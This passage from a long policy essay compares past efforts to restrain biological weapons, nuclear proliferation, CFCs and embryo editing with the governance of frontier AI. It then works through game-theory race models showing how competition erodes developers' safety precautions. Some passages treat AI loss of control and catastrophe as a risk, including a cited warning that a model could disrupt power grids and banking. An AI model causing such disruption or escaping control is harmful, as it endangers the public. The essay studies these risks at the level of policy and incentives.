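American intelligence had suspicions about the programme but learned its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. An earlier accident that killed dozens of people had not confirmed those suspicions. Ken Alibek, a Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, said that Soviet scientists assumed the Americans were cheating too. If Soviet leaders believed the same, the Convention failed for lack of trust, as cooperation can in a stag hunt. But they may equally have wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did.

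Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent much of the 1990s drafting an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss real cheating while exposing the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. The concern about missed cheating has some merit, because a fermenter that makes vaccines can also grow pathogens, and a weapons maker can clean it within days.

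The Convention has probably still done some good. Few governments are known to have had large programmes since 1975, none openly defends having one, and a scientist asked to work on such weapons knows that the work is illegal. But most countries already had little use for biological weapons, and the treaty was least effective at restraining the government with the strongest interest in them.

### Nuclear weapons spread more slowly than expected

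Four countries had nuclear weapons in March 1963, when President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that ten might have them by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Today nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union.

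The gap between forecast and outcome may overstate what treaties achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban, so he had reason to stress the danger. Forecasts at the time also tended to count countries that could build a bomb, many of which never seriously tried.

Still, several governments tried to acquire nuclear weapons and then stopped. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that states had never before voluntarily given an international body so much control. He thinks they did so because they firmly believed in the danger of nuclear war.

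Inspections helped most when two rivals were each willing to go without the bomb if the other did. Argentina and Brazil both had secret nuclear facilities under military rule, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other. Elsewhere, the United States discouraged nuclear weapons programmes by offering protection and threatening to withdraw it. In the 1970s it made South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for their defence, abandon their programmes.

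Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of American sanctions has prevented more nuclear weapons programmes than sanctions have stopped. Countries that relied on American trade and aid mostly did not start programmes, so the United States ended up imposing sanctions on countries that relied on it less, such as North Korea. Counting the sanctions that failed therefore makes the policy look less effective than it is. The effect of the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members is likewise hard to see, because countries joined before the ban could hurt them.

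The nuclear bargain has also failed repeatedly. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme until the country's defeat in 1991, after which the International Atomic Energy Agency sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, though other states still dispute whether it was valid, and tested a bomb in 2006. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency.

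Limits on the countries that already have nuclear weapons are weaker. The world has about 12,000 warheads, down from around 70,000 in the mid-1980s, but most of the reduction came in the two decades after the Cold War. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026 with no successor. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, although no nuclear power except North Korea has conducted a test explosion since 1998.

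### Cloning and editing human embryos

Human reproductive cloning means making a baby who is a genetic copy of another person. It became a serious prospect in 1997, when Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the only success in 277 attempts. Dozens of countries soon outlawed human reproductive cloning. The UN General Assembly could not agree on a binding treaty because some governments also wanted to ban the cloning of embryos for research. In 2005 it adopted a nonbinding declaration instead.

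No one has shown that they have cloned a person. This is weak evidence that bans on human cloning work, because few people want a clone, infertile couples have safer options, and the method remains dangerous. When researchers in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018, they transferred 79 embryos to surrogate mothers to get two healthy births.

Heritable genome editing, which makes changes to an embryo's genes that its descendants will inherit, is a better test. The CRISPR technique, introduced in 2012, made editing cheap and fairly precise, and many fertility clinics can implant an embryo. A survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues, *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), found that of the 96 countries with relevant policies, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it.

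In November 2018, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Their father had HIV, but clinics can prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the girls gained little. The edits also failed to reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and their effects on the girls' health are uncertain. A third child with edited genes was born in 2019.

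A reporter for *MIT Technology Review* had found He's entry in a clinical trial register and published the story just before the announcement. Several foreign scientists had known about his plans, and some had urged him to stop, but none had alerted the public. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Since 2021, Chinese criminal law has explicitly prohibited implanting edited or cloned human embryos.

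By the end of 2025, no scientist besides He Jiankui had announced the birth of a gene-edited baby. He left prison in 2022 and returned to research, planning to edit embryos to protect against Alzheimer's disease. Commercial interest has grown. In 2025, an American start-up called Preventive raised about $30 million, including money from OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, to study whether embryo editing can be safe. The same year, three scientific and industry groups in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. Scientists have mostly objected that the technique is not yet safe, an objection that will weaken as the technique improves.

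### How many abandoned technologies count?

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected dozens of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. He argues that these cases should make us somewhat less pessimistic about restraint. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet plan for a national computer network, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered.

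A long list of abandoned technologies proves little about restraint in the face of danger unless people wanted the technologies, could have made them work, and gave them up because of the harm they could do. Some of Maas's best-known examples don't meet all three conditions.

| Technology | Did anyone want it? | Was it feasible? | Main reason it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear-powered bomber | Yes, the Air Force | Doubtful, because shielding the crew took so much weight | Cost, and missiles that could do the job |
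| Edward Teller's ten-gigaton bomb | Hardly anyone but its designers | Probably | No military use |
| Radiological "death dust" | Armies, for a time | Partly | Other weapons worked better |
| Cloud seeding in the Vietnam War | Yes, the US military | Results uncertain | Press exposure and protest |
| Soviet computer network (OGAS) | Yes, its designers and some officials | Never tried on that scale | Rivalry between ministries |
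| Swedish atomic bomb | Yes, much of the military | Yes | Cost, reliance on the West, and fear of becoming a target |

Only Sweden's decision to give up the bomb clearly passes all three tests, and danger was just one of several reasons for it. The end of military cloud seeding comes close to passing. The cloud-seeding operation stopped in 1972, five years before governments signed the convention against using the weather as a weapon, although Maas credits treaties with ending it.

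Maas counters that there may be more cases than any list includes, because people remember the weapons that armies built and forget those they turned down. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked, when in fact someone chose to abandon it. Both points are fair, but missing records cannot show that the missing cases were examples of restraint. Maas does not claim that every case was about risk. He concludes that infighting, diplomacy and funding changes can also stop a technology, which gives governments more ways to intervene than a formal ban.

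CFCs meet the test more clearly than anything in the table. Industry wanted them, they worked extremely well, and countries gave them up because they were harmful.

### What the successes have in common

Five conditions recur in these cases: a good substitute, few producers, the ability to detect cheating, low military value, and wide agreement that the technology is harmful.

| | Substitute | Few producers | Visible cheating | Low military value | Agreement on harm |
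|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CFCs** | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| **Biological weapons** | Nuclear weapons, for the great powers | No | No | Disputed | Yes |
| **Nuclear weapons** | An ally's protection, for some | Yes | Mostly | No | Partly |
| **Heritable genome editing** | Embryo screening, for most couples | No | Rarely | Yes | For now |

CFCs met all five conditions and have come closest to disappearing. With only four cases, nobody can tell how much each condition contributed. But all four cases had some kind of substitute, which suggests that people give up a technology more readily when they can get most of what they wanted from it another way. South Korea wanted a bomb for protection from North Korea, and the United States could provide that protection.

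Countries can forgo a weapon even when it has high military value, as dozens that could build nuclear weapons have done. But this restraint can end when a threat returns. More than 160 countries joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving, because they feared a Russian attack.

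Countries may fail to give up a dangerous technology even when conditions are favourable, as they have with asbestos. It has good substitutes and little military value, only a handful of countries produce it, and its mines are impossible to hide. The World Health Organization holds that every type causes cancer, and around 70 countries have banned it. Yet the world still mines more than a million tonnes a year, about half of it in Russia. Since 2006, Russia, Kazakhstan and a few others have repeatedly blocked a proposal to add chrysotile, the only type still in wide use, to the Rotterdam Convention on hazardous chemicals, maintaining that people can use it safely. The listing would only require exporters to obtain the importing country's informed consent, not ban the trade.

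## How far does the comparison between climate and AI hold?

In March 2023, thousands of researchers and technology executives signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Nobody could enforce a pause, and the laboratories carried on. In *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem*, the philosopher Tim Juvshik argued that goodwill would not be enough, because a company that ignored the pause would get ahead of its rivals and still benefit from their caution. Juvshik considered climate change a close parallel, because greenhouse gases and the risks of AI both cross borders. He took the voluntary Paris Agreement as evidence that AI rules need enforcement, such as heavy fines or the power to shut down experiments.

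In 2023 the legal scholar Simon Chesterman drew a gloomier lesson in *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, published in Just Security. He sees the climate crisis as proof that international institutions handle collective problems badly, and he thinks AI is harder still because private companies hold so much of the power. The tragedy, in his view, is that those best able to regulate AI don't want to, and those who want to can't. He has proposed an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but notes that governments negotiated that one while the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still being felt; AI had caused no comparable harm when he wrote.

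Others find the history of climate policy encouraging. According to Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as they did when the essay appeared, around 2023. No government in the 1970s could have made the public pay that much for clean energy. Progress came from decades of research, subsidies and campaigning, so the essay recommends patience. A 2026 article in Resources, a magazine on energy and environmental policy, instead calls for legislators to set limits now. It describes AI as "climate change on steroids" because a catastrophe could come within years.

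These two pieces of advice are hard to combine. Solar power took about half a century to become cheap, and a society that expects dangerous AI within a few years cannot wait that long for a safer technology.

### Where the two problems differ

| | Climate change | Frontier AI | Restraint on AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of actors** | Billions of people burn fuel | A few developers and chip suppliers | Easier |
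| **Speed** | Decades to centuries | Possibly years | Mostly harder |
| **Visibility of harm** | Measurable warming | Some incidents, but no catastrophe yet | Harder |
| **Reversibility** | Warming lasts for centuries | Training can stop at once, but nobody can recall a released model | Mixed |
| **Reward for being first** | Small | Large, or widely believed to be | Harder |
| **Military value** | Armies need fuel, but can keep it while others cut emissions | High | Harder |
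| **Substitutes** | Solar, wind, batteries | Less capable systems, for some uses | Harder |
| **Monitoring** | Fuel statistics and satellites | Large data centres are visible, but the work inside is not | Mixed |
| **Expert agreement** | Nearly complete on the cause | Deep division over the danger | Harder |

The small number of actors is the main advantage for anyone trying to restrain AI. A government that limits fossil fuels has to change how nearly everyone travels and heats their home, and how farmers grow food. But only a few companies can train a frontier AI system, because training one takes a vast number of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest circuits. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum*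 that AI involves more diverse actors than climate change, which may be true of AI's users but not of those who build the most capable systems.

The advantage of having only a few companies to regulate may not last. Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computing power, and some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, for anyone to download. Rules for a few companies can therefore hold back the next frontier system much better than they can control existing ones.

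AI's rapid development leaves less time to negotiate than climate change does, but it also makes it harder for the people responsible to pass the harm on to later generations, as emitters can. If dangerous AI arrives within years, the executives and politicians who allow it will face the consequences themselves.

Scientists can measure warming to a fraction of a degree, but they have no instrument for measuring how close an AI system is to causing a catastrophe. Warnings about AI have become more concrete since Chesterman wrote. The article in Resources cites Anthropic's warning about its Mythos model, which could disrupt power grids and banking systems.

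Experts still disagree much more about AI than about climate change. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 surveyed AI researchers, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster such as human extinction. But many people who build AI openly acknowledge the danger, whereas the fossil fuel industry spent decades playing down the danger of its products.

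The lack of a good substitute may be the most serious disadvantage, given how much substitutes helped to eliminate CFCs. Solar power can be cheaper than coal, but the Second Thoughts essay considers it unlikely that safe AI will ever have such an advantage over unsafe AI. Customers want reliable systems, but a system can be reliable enough to sell and still be dangerous in rare cases.

The essay also predicts that AI safety will cost a trivial amount compared with the trillions of dollars needed to rebuild the energy system. That is plausible if safety means research and testing. If it means restraint, the main loss is the forgone benefit of AI, which raised economic growth to 10% a year in Jones's model.

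### One careless developer

In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett (2007) distinguishes global public goods by how countries' efforts combine. Some depend on the sum of all efforts, some on the weakest effort and some on the single best effort. If three countries contribute 6, 3 and 0 units of effort, the result is 9 for the first kind of good, 0 for the second and 6 for the third.

Deflecting an asteroid takes only one successful effort, and a country able to do it would gain by acting alone. Eradicating polio requires every country to succeed, because the virus can spread again from the last country where it survives. Reducing global emissions depends on the combined cuts of all countries. A review of *Why Cooperate?* points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little for their absence from a climate agreement to matter much.

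AI involves problems that depend on the single best effort, on the weakest link, and on everyone's combined effort. Discovering how to make AI systems safe depends on the best effort, because every developer can use a method once somebody has published it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that competitors share certain safety research, as Boeing and Airbus do, because it gives them little competitive edge. But applying the method is a weakest-link problem if one uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe. Nine careful developers could not then make up for a tenth that skips the safeguards. Cutting emissions is different, because nine countries can achieve most of what ten would. Gradual harms from AI, such as job losses or the spread of false information, add up more like emissions.

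As in a stag hunt, nobody who wants a weakest-link good gains by free-riding. Problems arise when some participants lack the means to contribute or don't value the result. Rich countries have helped to pay for polio vaccination in poor ones, and a careful AI developer might likewise gain by giving its safety methods to a careless rival, though this won't help if the rival doesn't believe in the danger.

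Defence against AI may work differently. If the most capable system could stop a dangerous one, everyone's safety would depend on the best defender instead of the most careless developer. This is a good argument for letting a careful developer get ahead, but only if the defence works before the dangerous system does damage.

### When everyone means well

A developer can cause a catastrophe without being selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several actors who all want what is best for everyone, and who each decide independently whether to carry out a project. Suppose the project is harmful, and each actor has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of *N* actors goes ahead is

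1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is 5%, the project goes ahead 23% of the time with five actors and 64% of the time with 20. The chance is also 64% if five developers each make four such decisions, one for each new model. The most optimistic actor decides the outcome, so adding well-meaning actors makes a mistake more likely.

Climate policy has the same problem wherever one country can make the decision for all the others. Bostrom and colleagues imagine 20 countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead, and the average global temperature drops by almost 1°C.

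Bostrom and colleagues suggest that such actors share their evidence and reasoning, and that each ask what the project is probably worth if everyone else has judged it harmful. A majority vote would help even more. If three of five actors had to approve the project, the chance of approving it by mistake would fall from 23% to about 0.1%. Requiring unanimity would go too far, because one mistaken member could block a good agreement. If 20 governments must all ratify a treaty, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty fails 64% of the time.

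These figures assume that the actors' mistakes are independent. AI developers read the same research and hire each other's staff, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If they always reached the same conclusion, the chance of a harmful project going ahead would stay at 5%, however many developers there were. Competition, by contrast, raises the risk, because a developer that expects a rival to go ahead anyway has less reason to act on its own doubts.

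*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without society's consent, and notes that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support conformity. A society that always waited for majority approval would have missed many discoveries and reforms. But societies survived the mistakes of past mavericks, such as Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. We can therefore learn little from their record about mistakes that would leave no chance to recover.

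### A permanent prisoner's dilemma?

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) rejects the comparison because of how the incentives develop over time. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most tasks. The essay ranks the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) for player A, player B and humanity, in that order.

| | Climate now | Climate later | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
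| **Both restrain** | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 4 |
| **Only A restrains** | 1, 4, 2 | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 4, 2 |
| **Only B restrains** | 4, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 4, 1, 2 |
| **Neither restrains** | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 |

In the short run, climate change is a prisoner's dilemma. As the damage mounts, a stable climate becomes the best outcome for everyone, and the game turns into a stag hunt. The essay compares this to overfishing, where the catch shrinks until cheating no longer benefits the cheater.

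It finds no such mechanism for AGI. Using an AI system does not wear out its capabilities, the first to succeed may win for good, and rivals can't see each other's progress or safety failures. The two players' rankings for AGI are the same as their current rankings for climate change. The argument therefore depends on whether the climate rankings change while the AGI rankings stay the same.

The climate half is doubtful, because mounting damage does not by itself turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where each country's best choice depends on what the other does. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a country that restrains itself loses 3, and its restraint gives each country 2. If worse damage raises that benefit to 2.9, a country still loses 0.1 by restraining itself, whatever the other does. If the benefit rises above 3, the country gains by restraining itself, again whatever the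 other does, and the dilemma ends.

A climate threshold could create a stag hunt, but Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that countries would need to know quite precisely where it lies. Cheaper clean energy and trade penalties can also change the incentives, but warming does not automatically produce either. Warming also does not make oil less useful in the way that overfishing makes fishing boats less useful. Even fisheries do not always recover in time. Fleets off Newfoundland, for example, kept fishing until the cod stock collapsed in the early 1990s.

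The AGI half of the comparison depends on the prize for winning the race, as the essay acknowledges. A developer that races and loses control of its system wins nothing. Suppose two developers each get 4 if both hold back. If only one races, it gets 10 and its rival gets −5, unless it loses control, in which case both get −20. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and the risk of losing control is the same as when only one races.

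With a 10% risk of losing control, racing alone is worth 7 on average. This is more than the 4 from mutual restraint, so the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. With a 30% risk, racing alone is worth only 1, so each developer prefers to hold back if the other does. Each still does better by racing if the other races, so the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the risk passes 20%.

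Evidence that advanced AI is hard to control could therefore give developers a stronger reason to hold back than mounting climate damage gives polluting countries. A country that pollutes suffers only a fraction of the harm it causes, while a developer that loses control could lose everything it hoped to win. The essay accepts that such evidence and monitoring of computing power could change the game, so "permanent" is too strong. AI development also need not be a single round, because developers release new models every few months and can respond to one another many times before anyone wins a final prize.

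*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Katzke and Futerman, treats a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches the same conclusion, but only after raising the assumed value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. It is therefore better evidence of what governments would have to believe for the conclusion to hold than of their actual beliefs. Roussel and colleagues find that either game is possible. In their model, states can sustain a mutual pause if they fear a loss of control enough, but they race if they fear it less and are closely matched.

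Even in a stag hunt, the players must trust each other. In the two-developer example, a developer that estimates the risk at 10% will race even if its rival estimates it at 30% and is willing to hold back. Disagreement among experts therefore matters more for AI than the essay's tables suggest.

### Who would lose from restraint at home?

Aklin and Mildenberger's account of climate politics, in which winners and losers inside each country fight over policy, partly fits AI. Investors are betting hundreds of billions of dollars on AI profits, and Nvidia alone is worth more than $5 trillion, according to the article in Resources. But owners of AI assets may have less to fear from restraint than coal mine owners do. Chips become outdated within a few years, and a limit on more capable systems would still let companies sell their existing ones. Even a pause could be expensive, though, because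 investors have paid for growth.

The AI industry began spending heavily on elections in 2025. That August, its supporters launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The network wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

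AI companies are divided over regulation, unlike the oil companies that fought the Kyoto Protocol. Public First, a rival to Leading the Future with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. By 20 October 2026, groups on Public First's side had spent about $39 million on congressional races, compared with about $34 million by Leading the Future, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. But Chesterman thinks the largest companies support regulation partly because they hope friendly rules will raise their competitors' costs.

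*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law. He narrowly lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

Polls suggest that most Americans want more restraint in AI development. In a CNBC survey reported by UA.News, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules, and 32% did not. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute ran that poll. It also published the 2023 letter and employs two of the paper's authors, but a Reuters/Ipsos survey supported the result.

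*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the November 2026 elections. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

Graham's defeat does not prove that voters were punishing the AI industry, because Democrats did well across the country. In exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Yet HR NEWS reported just before the election that voters did not rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes. These findings may differ because people readily agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it.

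Opponents of data centres also seem to worry more about electricity bills than about catastrophe. Their opposition has halted or delayed about $156 billion of potential investment in the United States, according to the article in Resources. The article recommends that developers offer communities more local benefits, as some wind and solar companies do. Such benefits may leave a town better off, but they would not make AI safer.

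Some governments, such as New York's, have regulated AI without waiting for others, much as European governments did on climate. Opponents of a halt to AI development still point to rivals abroad. Roussel and colleagues quote a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, that China would gain an enormous advantage if the United States stopped alone. This warning suits AI companies, just as Bush's objection to Kyoto suited oil companies. But it is harder to dismiss, because a country that stops developing AI alone may fall behind a military rival, whereas one that cuts its emissions alone may lose some of its industry.

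## Must AI developers race even if they fear the result?

The heads of several leading AI companies have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, yet their companies keep building more capable systems. Some may not mean the warnings, while others may believe that a less careful rival would build the same systems if they stopped. Researchers have modelled technology races to find out when fear of a rival leads developers to take risks they would all rather avoid.

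### How competition erodes safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

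A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care who wins when *e* is 0, but as *e* rises to 1, a rival's success becomes as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, and each knows the other's capability. Team A has a capability of 0.7 and team B has 0.5. If A chose a safety level of 0.6, its score would be 0.1. B could beat that with a safety level just under 0.4, which would give it an almost 40% chance of success instead of a payoff of 0. A therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.2, the size of its lead, so that B could not win even with no precautions. A then wins the race, but with an 80% chance of disaster.

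In general, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1. If the enmity in the example were 0.5, B would get some benefit from A's success and have less reason to take risks, so A could keep a safety level of 0.4. When µ is 1, two teams' capabilities differ by a third on average, so with an enmity of 1 the average chance of disaster is two-thirds.

If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level, *s*. Cutting it by one percentage point raises a team's chance of winning by 1/µ points, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing. But the cut adds a point of risk if the team wins, which has a 1/*n* chance with *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), which is 1/2 for two teams when µ and *e* are both 1.

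The table gives the chance of disaster that follows from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the leader tends to have a closer rival and each team is less likely to win and so suffer for its own carelessness. An exception occurs when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. A larger µ itself reduces the danger, because teams then differ more in skill and gain less by cutting corners.

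The teams in this model cannot decline to race, so the model is better for explaining how much safety developers sacrifice once they are racing than for showing that they have to race.

### When should rivals know about each other?

In every row of the table, the race is safest when the teams know nothing. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard. A leader that doesn't know its rival is close behind has less reason to skip safety precautions.

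Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that this danger depends on how much luck is involved. In their model, the state with the higher score does not always win. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 beats state 2 with probability

*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)).

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 88% if *m* is 10.

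When two states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if those capabilities are far apart but cut safety drastically if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead is highly decisive. Ignorance can also lead a state to race when it has no real opponent. During the Second World War, American scientists worked on the atomic bomb partly because they feared a German one. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the possibility seriously, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

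In both models, developers choose their safety level once and cannot respond to a rival. Information is more useful when they can respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two companies continually adjust their speed as the safe level of capability rises. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed. A company's own progress at top speed raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster is a constant λ whenever the leading system is above the safe level.

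If both companies race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep to the safe pace, profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but there is no risk. Both therefore prefer racing if

λ < (1 − *g*)(α − β).

A leader whose rival always races can still keep to the safe pace until the rival catches up. In the meantime, the leader loses (1 − *g*)α in growth but avoids the risk λ, so it will race only if λ is no higher than (1 − *g*)α.

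For example, let α be 20% a year, β 10% and *g* one half. If the risk of disaster is below 5% a year, both companies race. Between 5% and 10%, racing and keeping to the safe pace are both equilibria, and both companies prefer the safe pace. Above 10%, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Below 5%, both companies prefer the race, so they have no coordination problem with each other. Their interests conflict with those of everyone else, who would suffer the disaster without sharing the profits.

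In the middle range, each company keeps to the safe pace because cheating would lead its rival to start racing. This threat weakens if companies can hide their progress. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 15% a year, the companies can sustain the safe pace at a risk of 5.5% only if each discovers the other's progress within about a year. At a risk of 7%, they can tolerate a delay of nearly five years. If all these rates were ten times higher, the delays they could tolerate would be a tenth as long.

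Knowing a rival's capability can thus lead a developer to cut corners, but it also lets the developer trust a rival that is holding back. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing independent evaluators inside AI companies so that rivals learn about new systems before their release.

### What can one careful company achieve?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses illustrative numbers to compare what companies do separately with what they would choose together. In the example, three companies are developing AI that can already automate machine-learning engineering, and are working toward AI that outperforms scientists in every field. If a catastrophe happened along the way, all three would lose everything. Delay usually reduces the danger because safety research continues in the meantime.

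Under a rule that bound all three companies, they would accept another month's delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total danger along the way, by at least 0.25 percentage points. That reduction equals their monthly discount rate, so it offsets receiving their profits later. A company acting alone counts only its own third of the benefit, which triples the required reduction to 0.75 points. It also loses ground to its competitors by waiting, which adds another 7.5 points. It would therefore accept the delay only if the hazard fell by at least 8.25 points, 33 times the reduction required under the shared rule.

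| | Time to reach the most advanced AI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| One rule binds all three | 69 months | 6% |

If only one company slows to the pace the common rule would set, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction just over a quarter as large as the common rule would achieve.

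Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set how strongly companies compete for the market so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. The calculation therefore can't prove that competition causes the race. When Gan assumes a 25% risk instead, the common rule still lowers the risk to about 4%, but competition for the market accounts for less of the difference.

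Gan finds that companies would slow down to the common rule's pace if each immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable. No company could then get ahead by rushing. In practice, companies publish late and keep some of their research secret, and whatever they do publish also reaches foreign competitors.

### Why race for a prize that may destroy the winner?

Winning is worth something in all these models. *The Manhattan Trap* questions whether that is true for superintelligence, so it treats the race as a stag hunt.

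Roussel and colleagues find that two states may also be in a situation other than a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. If both fear a loss of control enough, each pauses whatever the other does, and there is no race. Or the leading state may pause while the weaker one races. The leader expects to win anyway and has more to lose from a catastrophe, while the weaker state sees the leader's caution as a chance to overtake rather than as reassurance.

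*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) defends the pessimistic view. It argues that when competitors decide whether to move first, a catastrophe that would strike them all cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the fear of losing. In the earlier game between two developers, the winner got 10 and the loser −5, unless the winner lost control, in which case both got −20. If both raced, each had an even chance of winning. Suppose one developer is certain to race, with a 30% risk of disaster. The other faces that 30% risk whether it races or not, so it may as well compete for the prize.

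The catastrophe cancels out only if a second racer adds nothing to the danger. Suppose that competition leads both developers to cut corners, raising the risk from 30% to 60%. Joining the race is then worth −11 on average and staying out is worth −9.5, so the second developer does better by staying out even though its rival is racing. In this example, it should stay out whenever its entry would raise the risk above about 53%. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, close rivals sacrifice more safety, which is a reason to expect some increase. The cancellation also gives a developer no reason to start a race if it trusts its rival to hold back, because there is no catastrophe if neither races.

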